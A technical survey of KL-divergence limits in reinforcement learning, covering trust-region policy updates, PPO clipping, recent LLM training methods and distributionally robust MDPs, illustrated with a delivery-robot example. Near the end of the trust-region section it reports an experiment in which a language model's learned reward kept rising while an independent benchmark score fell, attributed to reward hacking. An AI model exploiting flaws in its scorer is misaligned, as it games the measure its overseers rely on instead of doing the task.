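# KL-Constrained Policy Updates and Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning

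## Trajectories, KL divergence and what each method holds fixed

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions numerical scores and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two problems recur in its theory. First, data collected while the system behaves one way is a poor guide to very different behaviour, so a large change in behaviour can rely on estimates that no longer hold. Second, the simulator in which a system learns rarely matches the environment where people use it.

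Researchers address both difficulties with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Trust-region and related methods use it to limit how much the learner's behaviour can change during training. Distributionally robust methods use it to limit how far an imagined adversary can move the environment away from its model, and then train for the worst environment within that limit. The algebra is nearly the same in both cases, and some researchers have argued that limiting changes in the learner's behaviour already provides some of the protection that distributionally robust training gives against changes in the environment.

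### States, actions and whole trajectories

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice with states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for the next state s'. The transition probabilities are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return R is the sum of rewards along a run, often with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

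Suppose a delivery robot at a loading dock can take one parcel by either the ramp or the lift. In the simulator, it delivers the parcel nine times in ten by the ramp and six times in ten by the lift, which tends to jam. A delivery earns 1 and a failure 0, and then the run ends. A policy that chooses each route with probability 0.5 has an expected return of 0.75.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) write its probability as the probability of the first state, times π(a|s) for each action, times P(s'|s,a) for each transition. For the coin-tossing robot, the four trajectories have probabilities 0.45 (ramp, delivered), 0.05 (ramp, failed), 0.30 (lift, delivered) and 0.20 (lift, failed). The learner can change the policy factors, π(a|s), but not the dynamics factors,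 P(s'|s,a).

### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions q and p, KL(q||p) is the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If an outcome has positive probability under q but zero probability under p, the divergence is infinite. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) excludes that case in its definition.

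KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the robot goes from choosing the ramp and the lift with equal probability to taking the ramp with probability 0.8, KL(new||old) is 0.193 and KL(old||new) is 0.223. If the new policy never takes the lift, KL(new||old) is log 2, or 0.693, while KL(old||new) is infinite. The order hardly matters for small changes. When the probability of taking the ramp rises from 0.50 to 0.55, KL(new||old) is 0.00501 and KL(old||new) is 0.00503.

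There are three things a method may stay near, and each comes with a customary direction.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) limits KL(old||new), averaged over the states that the old policy visits, while maximising a surrogate objective that uses the old policy's data to estimate the new policy's gain. The old policy is the one that produced the latest training data. It is replaced at every update, so many small permitted steps can take the policy far from where it started.

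A reference policy stays fixed. When training language models, it is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and the usual penalty is on KL(new||reference). This penalizes the new policy for taking actions that the reference rarely takes, while KL(reference||new) would penalize it for dropping actions that the reference often takes.

Distributionally robust RL leaves the policy unconstrained and lets an adversary change the nominal dynamics, which are the transition probabilities of the model or simulator. *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a standard learning algorithm, allows for each state and action any transition distribution with KL(changed||nominal) below a fixed radius. With the KL divergence in this direction, the adversary can make a rare transition common, but no radius is large enough to let it introduce a transition that has probability zero in the simulator, such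 as a lift catching fire when the simulated lift never does.

These conventions depend partly on which samples are available. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that an unbiased gradient of KL(reference||policy) requires samples from the reference, while KL(policy||reference) is tractable with samples from the policy being trained. KL(reference||policy) is therefore more convenient with a fixed dataset from the reference. There are exceptions to the conventions. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) keeps a language model near both its previous policy and its reference, but measures the distance to the previous policy as KL(new||old) instead of the KL(old||new) usual in trust-region methods. In its ablation, the version with KL(old||new) learned more steadily but finished with consistently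 lower performance. This result covers one method on one family of tasks, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that the choice of direction can matter in practice.

(The labels "forward" and "reverse" are best ignored. Brekelmans and colleagues call KL(policy||reference) the forward divergence; the language-model papers call the same quantity reverse.)

A KL limit says little by itself about returns. The link is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

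TV(q,p) ≤ √(KL(q||p)/2).

The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation distance, so a small KL divergence forces a small change in the average of any bounded return. Schulman and colleagues use the weaker form TV² ≤ KL, without the factor of one half, which is enough for their proof but makes the constants more conservative than necessary.

### The chain rule

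So far the divergences have compared single choices or single transitions. Whole trajectories need one more step. Take a changed policy π₁ with changed dynamics P₁, and a baseline policy π₀ with dynamics P₀, both starting from the same distribution over first states. The ratio of the two trajectory probabilities is a product of ratios, so its logarithm is a sum:

log(p₁/p₀) = Σₜ log[π₁(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)] + Σₜ log[P₁(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)/P₀(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)].

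Averaging under the first distribution turns each logarithm into a KL divergence:

KL(p₁||p₀) = E₁ Σₜ [ KL(π₁||π₀ at sₜ) + KL(P₁||P₀ at sₜ,aₜ) ].

This is the chain rule for KL. The first term inside the bracket is the learner's and the second is the adversary's.

When the dynamics are the same on both sides, the second term vanishes. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives this line by line, leaving only the expected sum of the policy divergences. A KL penalty on whole trajectories then penalizes only changes in the policy. If there are no actions and only the transitions differ, the second term remains. For two stationary Markov chains over n steps, *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) shows that the total divergence is the divergence between the starting distributions plus n times the average divergence between the transition rules. This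 total grows linearly with n. For example, a hundred steps at 0.01 nats each add up to 1 nat, where Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that no event changes probability by more than about 0.71.

Both terms are nonzero if the robot's policy changes from a fair coin to choosing the ramp with probability 0.8, and a wet floor cuts the ramp's success rate from 0.9 to 0.7. The policy term is 0.193. The change in the ramp's success rate has a divergence of 0.154, but the robot uses the ramp in only 80% of runs, so it contributes 0.123. The sum, 0.316, matches a direct calculation over the four trajectories. If the robot had kept its fair coin, the same wet floor would have contributed 0.077.

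The two terms are separate but not independent, because each is weighted by the states and actions that the changed policy and the changed dynamics together produce. If the policy avoids the ramp, for example, a fault in the ramp barely changes the trajectory distribution.

Separating the policy and dynamics terms allows each to be weighted differently. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, put one weight on the policy's divergence and an independent weight on the divergence of an artificial set of dynamics. The sign of the second weight determines whether those dynamics work against the controller or in its favour. Earlier formulations, they note, mostly used a single KL term over entire trajectories, which gives both divergences the same weight.

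### The most a chooser can gain, the least an adversary can leave

With prices on divergence, the remaining problem is what someone does when tilting a distribution costs b per nat. Let the reward R have distribution p, and let a chooser replace p with any q. The Gibbs formula, which also carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan, gives the best result in closed form:

max over q of { E_q[R] − b KL(q||p) } = b log E_p[exp(R/b)].

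An adversary with the same price, who wants the reward low, gets

min over q of { E_q[R] + b KL(q||p) } = −b log E_p[exp(−R/b)].

The proof is short. Let q* be proportional to p·exp(R/b). Writing out KL(q||q*) and rearranging gives

E_q[R] − b KL(q||p) = b log E_p[exp(R/b)] − b KL(q||q*).

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only at q = q*, so q* is the best choice and the first term on the right is its value. Putting −R in place of R gives the adversary's formula, with a tilt proportional to p·exp(−R/b). Its right-hand side is the entropic risk of R, a value that weights bad outcomes more heavily. (Control papers tend to write costs in place of rewards, which exchanges the two signs.)

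The chooser's formula holds whenever the exponential moment E[exp(R/b)] is finite. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) states the same condition and credits the result to Dai Pra and colleagues (1996). Bounded rewards satisfy this condition, but a reward with a heavy upper tail may not, in which case the chooser's value is infinite however large the penalty coefficient b is.

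A reward that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 0.900 without any tilt. At b = 1, the chooser raises the probability of success to 0.961, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.026 leaves 0.935. The adversary lowers the probability to 0.768, and adding the penalty of 0.073 gives 0.841. The adversary moves the value further because there is more room below 0.9 than above it.

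The value 0.841 includes the adversary's KL penalty, so it is not the robot's expected return in any environment. In the environment the adversary picks, the expected return is 0.768. The success probability has changed by 0.132, which is below the upper bound of 0.192 from Pinsker's inequality.

It also matters what the 0.9 measures. The learner can raise it if it is the probability that a reference policy picks the rewarding action, and 0.935 is then a value it can obtain. But if the 0.9 is the ramp's success rate, the learner cannot raise it, and tilting toward success amounts to assuming good luck. *Kullback-Leibler-Quadratic Optimal Control* (Cammardella, Bušić and Meyn, 2020) addresses this problem in designing randomised control for large populations of water heaters. An exponential tilt of the entire trajectory distribution would change both the decisions and the random events that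 no controller governs. The preliminary work therefore assumed deterministic dynamics. The later version splits the nominal distribution into its two conditional parts and tilts only the controlled one.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, observed that one expression, (1/α) log E[exp(αR)], covers the learner, chance and the opponent. It approaches the maximum reward for large positive α, the average as α approaches zero, and the minimum for large negative α. Because each node of a decision tree can have its own α, the usual rules for games against nature and against opponents are special cases. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, apply the idea to MDPs, with one parameter for actions and another for transitions. The robust Bellman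 equation (the step-by-step recursion for worst-case values) is at one extreme of their scheme, although general uncertainty sets require a broader notion of uncertainty than a single probability distribution.

*InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) tests the pessimistic tilt on a simulated reservoir. It uses the formula twice, over controls to smooth the optimisation and over transitions to guard against errors in the inflow model. When the inflow model was right, pessimism about the transitions raised the average cost over 3,000 simulated trajectories by 4.6% but cut the average of the costliest tenth by 11.2%. When mean inflow in the dry season was 40% below the model, pessimism cut the average of the costliest tenth by 11.5%, but the difference in overall average cost was indistinguishable from zero. The reservoir is a synthetic benchmark, so these percentages illustrate the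 mechanism more than they estimate its effect on a real dam.

The formula covers only two of the three anchors. It requires the distribution that moves to come first in the divergence, as in KL(new||reference) and KL(changed||nominal), but Schulman and colleagues' KL(old||new) puts it second. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two objectives for a reference policy, which have different optima. With the new policy first, the best policy is the reference times exp(R/b), rescaled to sum to one. With the new policy second, it is b·reference/(c − R), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The difference is slight for the small steps of a trust region, but a theorem about the exponential tilt does not apply exactly.

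### Budgets and prices

The formulas penalize the divergence by b per nat without limiting it, whereas many methods use a hard constraint, which caps the divergence at r and applies no penalty below that. A Lagrange multiplier connects the two forms.

Consider an adversary who minimises E_q[R] subject to KL(q||p) ≤ r. Add b·(KL(q||p) − r) to the objective, for some b ≥ 0, and drop the constraint. For every q within the budget the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum of the new problem cannot lie above the true worst case. By the Gibbs formula that minimum is −b log E_p[exp(−R/b)] − br. Each b thus provides a lower bound, and because the problem is convex the best b closes the gap:

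worst case = max over b of { −b log E_p[exp(−R/b)] − br }.

A search over every possible distribution has become a search over one number. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) goes through these steps for a single state and action. (Readers who follow its derivation should watch the symbol η, which starts out as the price and ends up as its reciprocal.)

In the example, a KL budget of 0.073 corresponds to a Lagrange multiplier of 1. The worst-case value is 0.841 − 0.073 = 0.768, which occurs in the same tilted environment as before. Whenever the optimal multiplier is positive, the adversary uses the whole budget. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves this for robust MDPs in a lemma. The multiplier falls to zero only when the budget is large enough for the adversary to make failure certain,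 which in this example requires log 10, or 2.303 nats.

This correspondence between a KL multiplier and a radius holds for one problem at a time. If the reward is scaled up tenfold while the multiplier stays at 1, the adversary's optimal KL divergence rises to 2.298 nats and the probability of success falls below one in a thousand. With a fixed radius of 0.073 nats, that probability stays at 0.768 at any reward scale. The results differ because only the multiplier has the units of the reward. For the same reason, a single multiplier applied throughout an MDP corresponds to a different radius in each state, large where the next states differ greatly in value and close to zero where their values are similar. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft version of distributionally robust control, in which the designer sets the multiplier in advance instead of solving for the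 one that fits a given radius.

Policy-update methods and robust MDPs both use penalties as well as hard constraints. Schulman and colleagues derived a penalty, but the coefficient from their theory would have made the steps very small, so they replaced it with a hard constraint. For robust MDPs, *DR-SAC* uses a constraint with a fixed radius, while *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) also analyses a version in which the adversary is penalised by b per nat of divergence from the nominal dynamics.

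### Is a limit on the policy a form of robustness?

The chain rule suggests that it is not, at least for the dynamics. When the robot in the earlier example switches from a fair coin to taking the ramp with probability 0.8, its expected return under the nominal dynamics rises from 0.75 to 0.84. If the ramp's true success rate is 0.5, the same switch lowers the return from 0.55 to 0.52. The policy divergence is 0.193 in both cases because it does not depend on the ramp's success rate.

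The Gibbs formula suggests that limiting the policy's KL is a form of robustness. A KL penalty on the policy has a dual form with an adversary, and Brekelmans and colleagues show that this adversary changes the reward function within a limited set. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes related work, including a formal proof that policy regularisation solves a particular kind of robust MDP with uncertain rewards. These results are consistent with the chain rule because they concern changes to rewards rather than to transition probabilities. The positions differ on which changes in the reward or the dynamics the policy is robust to, and by how much.

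## Trust-region methods: a KL limit that makes each update reliable

Trust-region researchers use the KL limit to keep each new policy close enough to the old one that the old policy's data is still informative about it. They do not present the limit as protection against a wrong simulator or a wrong reward.

### From the old policy's data to the new policy's return

Let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) the same quantity when the first action is a. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better action a is than the old policy's average behaviour in that state. Under the old policy the advantage therefore averages zero in every state. Write J for a policy's expected return and γ for the discount factor. The performance difference identity, which Schulman and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford (2002), is

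J(new) − J(old) = E_new Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ,aₜ).

The proof uses the fact that A(s,a) is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. If we sum these terms, with discounting, along a run of the new policy, each γV(s′) cancels the −V of the following step, which leaves the return of the run minus V of its first state. The average of this difference over runs is J(new) − J(old), because both policies start from the same distribution over first states.

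Grouping the terms by state gives

J(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ new(a|s) A(s,a),

where ρ_new(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy. This is the term the learner lacks, since it has only watched the old policy. The surrogate objective L(new) is the same expression with ρ_old in place of ρ_new. The learner can estimate L from old runs by weighting each sampled action by the ratio new(a|s)/old(a|s). At new = old the surrogate has the same value and the same gradient as J, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. The gradient gives no indication of how small the step has to be.

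Adding a second decision to the delivery robot example shows the problem. Suppose the ramp now ends at a junction, where a left turn gives the usual 0.9 chance of delivery and a right turn gives none. The old policy takes the ramp in 5% of runs and always turns left, for an expected return of 0.615. A new policy always takes the ramp but turns right half the time, for an expected return of 0.45. Its surrogate value is still 0.878, because the surrogate includes the full benefit of the ramp but weights the bad turns by how often the old policy reached the junction.

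A shorter step in the same direction takes the ramp in 10% of runs and turns right on 5% of visits to the junction. Its surrogate value is 0.6278 and its true return is 0.6255. For both steps, the error equals the change in how often the robot reaches the junction times the average loss from its new behaviour there, which is 0.95 × 0.45 for the long step and 0.05 × 0.045 for the short one. A shorter step reduces both factors, so the error shrinks much faster than the step size.

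### The lower bound

Schulman and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem. Suppose that in every state the total variation distance between the old and new action distributions is at most α, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage of any action. In one of their two proofs, they run the policies side by side. The argument has three steps.

1. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε in size. The old policy's is zero, and the new policy has moved at most α of the probability.
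2. The two runs can share their randomness so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. By step t they have parted with probability at most αt. Averaging the advantage from step 1 over the wrong states therefore causes an error of at most 2αt × 2αε.
3. The discounted sum of 4α²εt over all steps is 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

Replacing α² with the KL divergence, which is at least as large, gives

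J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · maxₛ KL(old||new at s), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Kakade and Langford had already proved a bound of this form, but only for mixtures that follow the old policy with probability 1 − α and another policy with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of stochastic policies.

When new = old, the right-hand side equals J(old), so its maximum over new policies is at least J(old). The policy that attains this maximum has a true return at least as high, so repeating the update never lowers the return.

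This guarantee is odd because it assumes exact advantages. A learner with exact advantages and a free choice in each state could take the best action everywhere, as classical policy iteration does, and the identity would guarantee improvement without any limit on the step. The limit becomes useful when one neural network has to serve all states, so that a gain in one state can bring a loss in another, or when the advantages contain sampling error. The theorem bounds the damage from the shared network but does not account for sampling error.

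The constant C is also very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 39,600. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, yet a divergence of 0.01 nats in a single state makes the penalty at least 396. Keeping the penalty below 1 would require a divergence under 0.000025 nats in every state.

### What practice keeps of the theorem

Schulman and colleagues built Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) on the bound but replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. They limited the average divergence instead of the maximum because a constraint in every state would be impractical. They call the average a heuristic approximation and report that it performed about as well as the maximum in their experiments.

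The average and maximum KL can differ greatly. Suppose the robot's new policy differs from the old one only at the junction, where it now turns right half the time. KL(old||new) is 0.693 at the junction but only 0.033 when averaged over the states that the old policy visits. A limit of 0.05 on the average allows this change, but the same limit on the maximum would block it.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked out what the average version does guarantee. Their bound uses the average divergence, but the error term now grows with the square root of the KL instead of the KL itself. The old policy always satisfies the constraint, with a surrogate gain of zero, so the best permitted policy has a surrogate gain of at least zero. Only the error term is left:

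J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2r) · γε′/(1−γ)²,

where r is the KL limit and ε′ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state. This is a limit on how much worse the policy can get in one update. It does not guarantee improvement. With r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 1,400 times ε′. For rewards between 0 and 1, that is informative only if ε′ is below about 0.07.

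(A penalty on the square root of the average KL would bring the improvement guarantee back. But the square root grows in proportion to the step, as the surrogate gain does, so a large enough coefficient stops the policy from moving at all.)

Achiam and colleagues state their result for KL(new||old), while *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) gives the corresponding bound for KL(old||new), the order that TRPO uses. This kind of guarantee holds for either order. As *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the proofs use the total variation distance, which is symmetric, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in terms of the KL in either direction.

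Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which followed in 2017 and became the standard algorithm for training language models, drops the divergence. Instead, it clips the ratio new(a|s)/old(a|s) for each sampled action, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8 brings no further gain, so the gradient from that sample becomes zero. Clipping doesn't move the ratio back into range, and gradients from other samples can still move it further out.

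*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how clipping relates to the theorem. The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |ratio − 1| under the old policy, so PPO in effect estimates the distance from one sample. For a language model, whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, that estimate can be badly wrong. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although it shifts less than 0.01 of the probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 shifts 0.19, but the ratio is 0.808, just inside the range. If all the other tokens are treated as a single alternative, KL(old||new) is 0.0095 for the first change, which PPO clips, and 0.181 for the second, which it permits.

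### Relative entropy policy search and mirror descent

A second line of research derived similar updates from convex optimisation. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced in 2010, limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies' joint distributions over states and actions. These distributions describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. By the chain rule, this divergence is the average KL between the policies plus the KL between their state distributions. An update that leads the robot to unfamiliar places therefore uses more of the limit under REPS than under TRPO, even if it barely changes the policy's choices in each state.

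Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, show that both algorithms are forms of mirror descent. This is a general optimisation method in which every step maximises the objective minus 1/η times a divergence from the current point, where η is the step size. The average reward is linear in the joint state-action distribution, so the method suits the problem well. REPS is mirror descent with the joint KL, apart from using a constraint where mirror descent has a penalty, which only changes the step size. TRPO is an approximation: its divergence covers only the policies, and it averages over the old policy's states where exact mirror descent would use the new policy's. In return the update has a closed form:

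new(a|s) ∝ old(a|s) · exp(ηA(s,a)).

This is the exponential tilt from the Gibbs formula, with a price of b = 1/η per nat, applied separately in each state.

Schulman and colleagues had claimed only that the return never falls, which would still allow it to stall below the optimum. Neu and colleagues prove that with the closed-form update, the return converges to the optimum. The update is identical to an earlier algorithm, MDP-E, for which Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had shown that the total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In an unchanging environment, the average return of the successive policies therefore approaches the optimum. The update also never lowers the expected advantage in any state, so the return never falls and the latest policy does at least as well as the average.

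The result is correct, but it assumes a finite MDP, exact evaluation of every policy, and a separate update for each state, conditions that large applications do not meet. The proof also uses a penalty on KL(new||old), whereas TRPO constrains KL(old||new). Neu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the learning rate, which overlooks the order of the arguments, though the order hardly matters for small steps. The optimum is also specific to the MDP that supplied the advantages.

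Their own experiment tested the algorithms without exact evaluation, on a grid where moves succeed with probability 0.9, small rewards are nearby and the largest is far away. Each algorithm estimated the transition probabilities from its own samples. With a very small step size, every algorithm did poorly. With a very large one, they all settled early on a reward of intermediate size. With step sizes in between, the methods with a moving reference, including TRPO, found the best route in only some runs. A variant with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed η never found it.

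### A reference that moves

The closed form shows how far many small steps can move a policy. In an example with one state and two actions, the better action starts at probability 0.01, its advantage over the other is always 1, and the step size is 0.5. Each update adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the better action, which start at −4.60. After 20 updates, the log-odds are 5.40, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9955.

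Each of the 20 updates has a KL(new||old) of at most 0.031 nats, and together they sum to 0.25. The KL divergence of the final policy from the first is 4.56 nats. Divergences along a path do not add up to the divergence between its ends, so limiting each step, or even the sum of the steps, does little to limit the distance from the start. If the same penalty had used a fixed reference policy, the probability of the better action would have risen from 0.01 to 0.016 and stayed there however many updates followed.

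Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update, then collect new data from the updated policy. Because each new batch covers the current policy, the limit was never meant to keep the policy near its starting point. The KL limit is therefore not evidence that a trained model is still close to the model before training.

The same accumulation reduces the effect of estimation errors. Applying the closed form k times gives a policy proportional to the first policy times exp(η · the sum of all k advantage estimates). If each estimate contains an independent error, the errors partly cancel in the sum. For instance, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1. A learner that always picks the best action under its latest estimate is exposed to the full 0.5 every time. *Leverage the Average*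 (Vieillard et al., 2020) proves a version of this for approximate value iteration, which improves its value estimates by repeated one-step updates. With a KL penalty towards the previous policy, the bound on the final policy's shortfall depends on the average of the estimation errors, whereas the usual bound adds up their sizes.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for the moving reference, because it deals with the sampling error that the TRPO theorem leaves out. However, it applies only to noise. Averaging does not reduce errors that have the same sign at every update, such as those from a faulty simulator.

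### Limiting the divergence directly in language models

Language-model training renewed attention to the gap between clipping and the theorem. In this setting, the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a single reward usually arrives at the end of the response. The usual algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that keeps the clipping and computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The theory has barely changed, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the bound of Schulman and colleagues, stated with the total variation distance. Several recent methods try to enforce something closer to that bound.

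Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, keeps PPO's structure but changes the test that blocks an update. It ignores a sample if the update would move the token's probability further from its value under the old policy and the estimated divergence in that state already exceeds a threshold. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so they treat all tokens other than the sampled one as a single category and compute the divergence over the resulting two categories. This gives a lower bound on the true divergence. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

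Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach a score of 100%. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. To find the updates responsible, they blocked different sets of updates. Blocking those that cut a penalised token's probability by more than 0.5 was enough to prevent the collapse, although they made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only cuts of more than 0.8 did not prevent it.

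Qi and colleagues also tested which policy the change should be measured from. Language-model training commonly uses one piece of software to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Many implementations measure the policy's change from the probabilities that the training software recomputes. When they switched DPPO to that reference and changed nothing else, training collapsed. The limit worked only when they measured distance from the policy that had produced the data, as the theorem requires.

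In all five larger experiments, on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO ended with higher scores on competition mathematics than GRPO, which collapsed in one of them.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit for every token by projection. If the KL(new||old) of the next-token distribution exceeds the limit during training, TROLL replaces the new distribution with the closest one that satisfies the limit. This replacement is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions, so finding it only requires searching for the weight, a single number. Unlike clipping, the projection still passes a gradient for the tokens it affects. Keeping 5 to 10 tokens per position usually preserves 99.999% of the probability, so the projection adds little overhead.

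Becker and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, with five algorithms, each with clipping and with the projection. On held-out problems from the training collection, replacing clipping with the projection raised the success rate from 0.640 to 0.691 with GRPO and from 0.602 to 0.715 with PPO. With a variant called GSPO, the success rate ended at 0.000 with clipping and 0.706 with the projection. On a broader set of mathematics tests, the projection raised GRPO's score by only one point, from 0.541 to 0.551, and with another variant, Dr.GRPO, it scored slightly lower than clipping (0.546 against 0.549). Code generation improved by 7 to 18 percentage points. The projection altered about as many tokens as clipping did, so the gains do not come simply from restraining more tokens. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with up to 14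 billion parameters.

Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, limit KL(new||old) over entire responses, separately for each prompt. The optimal policy is again an exponential tilt, and the price λ that matches a limit δ is the one that minimises

λ(δ + log E_old[exp(R/λ)]).

This is the adversary's KL-limited problem with the policy maximizing expected reward instead of the adversary minimizing it. QUATRO solves the policy's version separately for each prompt, using eight sampled responses. Prompts whose rewards vary more tend to get a larger Lagrange multiplier on the KL limit, which makes their updates gentler.

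In the main tests, models trained on 7,500 math problems were scored by Pass@k, the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of k attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model size | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 31.66 | 64.36 |
| 1.5 billion | GSPO | 32.15 | 60.85 |
| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, δ = 0.1 | 32.63 | 63.65 |
| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, δ = 0.01 | 31.02 | 65.79 |
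| 1.5 billion | QUATRO, δ = 0.001 | 29.73 | 68.68 |
| 7 billion | GSPO | 40.05 | 65.70 |
| 7 billion | QUATRO, δ = 0.01 | 40.08 | 71.72 |
| 7 billion | QUATRO, δ = 0.001 | 37.82 | 73.41 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement over the baselines, but for the smaller model no single δ achieves it. The loosest limit does best on the first attempt but falls behind GRPO at 256 attempts, and the tightest does the reverse. A tight limit more clearly preserves variety. The policy's final entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are, was 0.14 to 0.23 with QUATRO and 0.05 to 0.07 with three clipping-based methods. QUATRO also stayed stable when Lee and colleagues reused each batch of responses for several updates or raised the learning rate, both of which destabilised GSPO. A real trust region ought to help most in these conditions, because they are where the new policy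 drifts furthest from its data.

### The environment in the guarantee

The theorem guarantees that, if the advantages are exact and the penalty applies in every state, the new policy's expected return is no lower than the old policy's in the environment that supplied the data. Both returns in the bound are defined under the same transition probabilities and reward. The proof of the identity depends on this, since the terms γV(s′) − V(s) add up to the advantage only if s′ comes from the dynamics under which the learner estimated V.

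The guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the data, even if that environment is a simulator. If a robot learns on the real ramp while the floor is wet, the guarantee covers that ramp only until the floor dries.

Likewise, the theorem covers only the reward used in training, as an experiment by Qi and colleagues illustrates. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a learned reward, which is a score that another model gives to each response. DPPO raised this reward faster than GRPO did, to 51.3 against 36.7 after 150 updates and to 70.3 against 45.2 after 450. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. There, the DPPO model from update 150 won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 77.1% for GRPO. They chose that DPPO model because later versions scored lower on the benchmark, so the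 80.9% is probably slightly too high. After update 150, the learned reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell, even though the trust region kept training stable throughout. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the scoring model.

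## Robust Markov decision processes: the worst dynamics within a KL distance

The trust-region guarantee holds only in the environment that supplied the data. Researchers who work on robust Markov decision processes study the case where that environment differs from the real one. They hold that a method can withstand errors in the dynamics only if it models those errors directly. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. Unlike a trust-region method, this approach does not limit how far the policy can move.

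Robust MDPs were originally motivated by estimation error. Transition probabilities usually come from historical data, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal policies may be very sensitive to errors in them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complains that practitioners treated the estimates as exact. Optimising makes the problem worse, because the action that looks best is often one whose estimate is too high. Suppose twenty routes each have a 60% chance of success, and the robot tries each one ten times. On average, the best-looking route will show a success rate of about 87%. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, note that in a sequential problem this bias persists through the whole planning period and does more damage than in a single decision.

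### The uncertainty set and the robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution P₀(·|s,a) of the nominal model with a set of distributions, called an uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the dynamics these sets allow, and the robust-optimal policy has the highest robust value. A KL uncertainty set of radius δ contains every distribution q with KL(q||P₀(·|s,a)) ≤ δ for a given state s and action a.

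Such a set is rectangular, meaning the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for each state and action. It can make the ramp as bad as the radius allows and still do the same to the lift, and to the ramp on the next visit.

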